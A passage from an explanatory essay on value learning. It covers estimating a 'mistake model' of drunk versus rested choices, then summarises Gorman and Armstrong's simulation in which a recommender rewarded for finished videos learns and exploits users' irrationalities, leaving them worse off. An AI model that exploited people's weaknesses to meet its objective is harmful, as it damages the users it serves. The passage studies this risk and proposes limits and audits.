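Much of the mistake model can be estimated from how people's choices change with the payments. With the earlier figures, a rested person is equally likely to choose either option when stopping comes with a charge worth 1 unit, and a drunk person when it comes with a payment worth 1 unit, so alcohol has moved the switching point by 2 units. How steeply the answers change around that point gives β, provided alcohol doesn't also change how much money matters to the person. Choices between sums of money would partly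 check this assumption.

| Quantity | Would the study identify it? |
|---|---|
| β for each condition and type of question | Yes, relative to the value of money |
| b on questions with known answers | Yes |
| How far alcohol moves the switching point for wine | Yes |
| How much errors made on the same evening resemble each other | Roughly, with enough repeated questions |
| How often people later stand by each choice | Yes, for the two later dates |
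| Whether the rested or the drunk switching point is correct | No |
| Whether alcohol adds a bias or makes wine more valuable that evening | No |
| A bias that is equally strong on both evenings | Only on questions with known answers |
| The effect on people who depend on alcohol, or who drink much more at home | No |

Suppose each person answers 50 questions with known answers in each condition and is right 88 percent of the time when rested and 62 percent when drunk. The estimated difference of 26 points for one person would have a standard error of about 8 points. Averaging over 40 people would reduce the error to about 1.3 points, or somewhat more because people differ. The study would give a good average for a first mistake model, but a poor guide to how alcohol affects a particular person. Participants would also usually notice whether they had drunk alcohol, so some of the effect could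 come from how they expect drunk people to behave.

The step from facts to values would still need an assumption. Someone who becomes careless about false statements when drunk probably becomes careless about plans too, but their errors about plans may be biased in a direction that factual questions can't reveal. The later answers help only if the designer has decided they count for more. If the designer makes that decision openly, though, the study could replace most of the invented numbers with measured ones.

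### Whether a mistake model helps a system exploit people

A system that knows when people misjudge their own interests can use that knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only people's values has to offer them something they want in order to reach its own goals, whereas one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit those without offering anything in return.

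They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender that earns a point whenever a user watches a video to the end. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos. Every video has five features that matter to users' preferences and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The closer the video's features are to the user's tastes and weaknesses, the more likely the user is to finish it:

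P(finishes the video) = exp(−(distance from tastes)² − (distance from weaknesses)²)

The user benefits only from a good match with their tastes. If the first squared distance is more than 0.1, they would have been better off doing something else.

Suppose one video has squared distances of 0.05 from the user's tastes and 0.6 from their weaknesses. The user finishes it 52 percent of the time and is glad they did. A second video has squared distances of 0.15 from their tastes and 0.05 from their weaknesses. The user finishes it 82 percent of the time, although it wastes their evening, and the recommender picks it over the first.

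In the simulation, a recommender given information about users' irrationalities from the start harmed them most at first, and one given only their preferences harmed them least. With a recommender given both, people finished about 77 percent of the videos and ended up worse off by about 2.4 units on average. For comparison, Gorman and Armstrong included a system that always picked the video that best matched the user's tastes. People finished only 46 percent of its videos but gained about 3 units.

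The results also suggest that withholding the mistake model from the recommenders that aimed for finished videos would only have delayed the harm. They all drifted towards the same harm of about 2.4 units, including the one that began with no knowledge of users, because they learned people's weaknesses from which recommendations worked. Changing the recommender's goal turned that loss into a gain of 3 units. The delay could still be useful during development, when designers may not have noticed yet that a system has the wrong goal.

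The simulation is also weak evidence for how much worse it is for an algorithm to know a user's irrationalities than to know their tastes. Both affect viewing in exactly the same way in the formula, but only tastes count towards the user's benefit, so the ranking of the dangers follows from how the model is set up. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that real exploitation may do harm of its own, which the simulation leaves out.

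They recommend that systems learn values directly, instead of first learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. But they accept that a system can't learn values from behaviour without extra assumptions. One example they give is that a person would want to be rid of unconscious prejudices and fears, which is already a small part of a mistake model. A system with no mistake model would assume the midnight orders reflect what the drinker really wants and keep delivering wine, which harms the drinker without any intent to exploit them.

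The weights for interpreting reports also predict behaviour, so a designer can't make the knowledge safe by storing only those weights. In the earlier table, a person who would be better off stopping asks for the bottle 12 percent of the time when rested and 62 percent when drunk. An assistant needs those figures to discount the midnight request, but a wine merchant could use them to decide when to advertise.

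The designer can restrict who uses the mistake model and for what. A developer who corrects ratings for fatigue can do so while fitting the reward function, and need not give the finished chatbot any means of detecting tired users. The drinker's assistant does need to recognise drunkenness as it happens, but its designer could let it use that information only to wait, ask again or decline, never to time an offer. An auditor could test this by comparing how often the assistant suggests a purchase to people when they are drunk and when they are sober.
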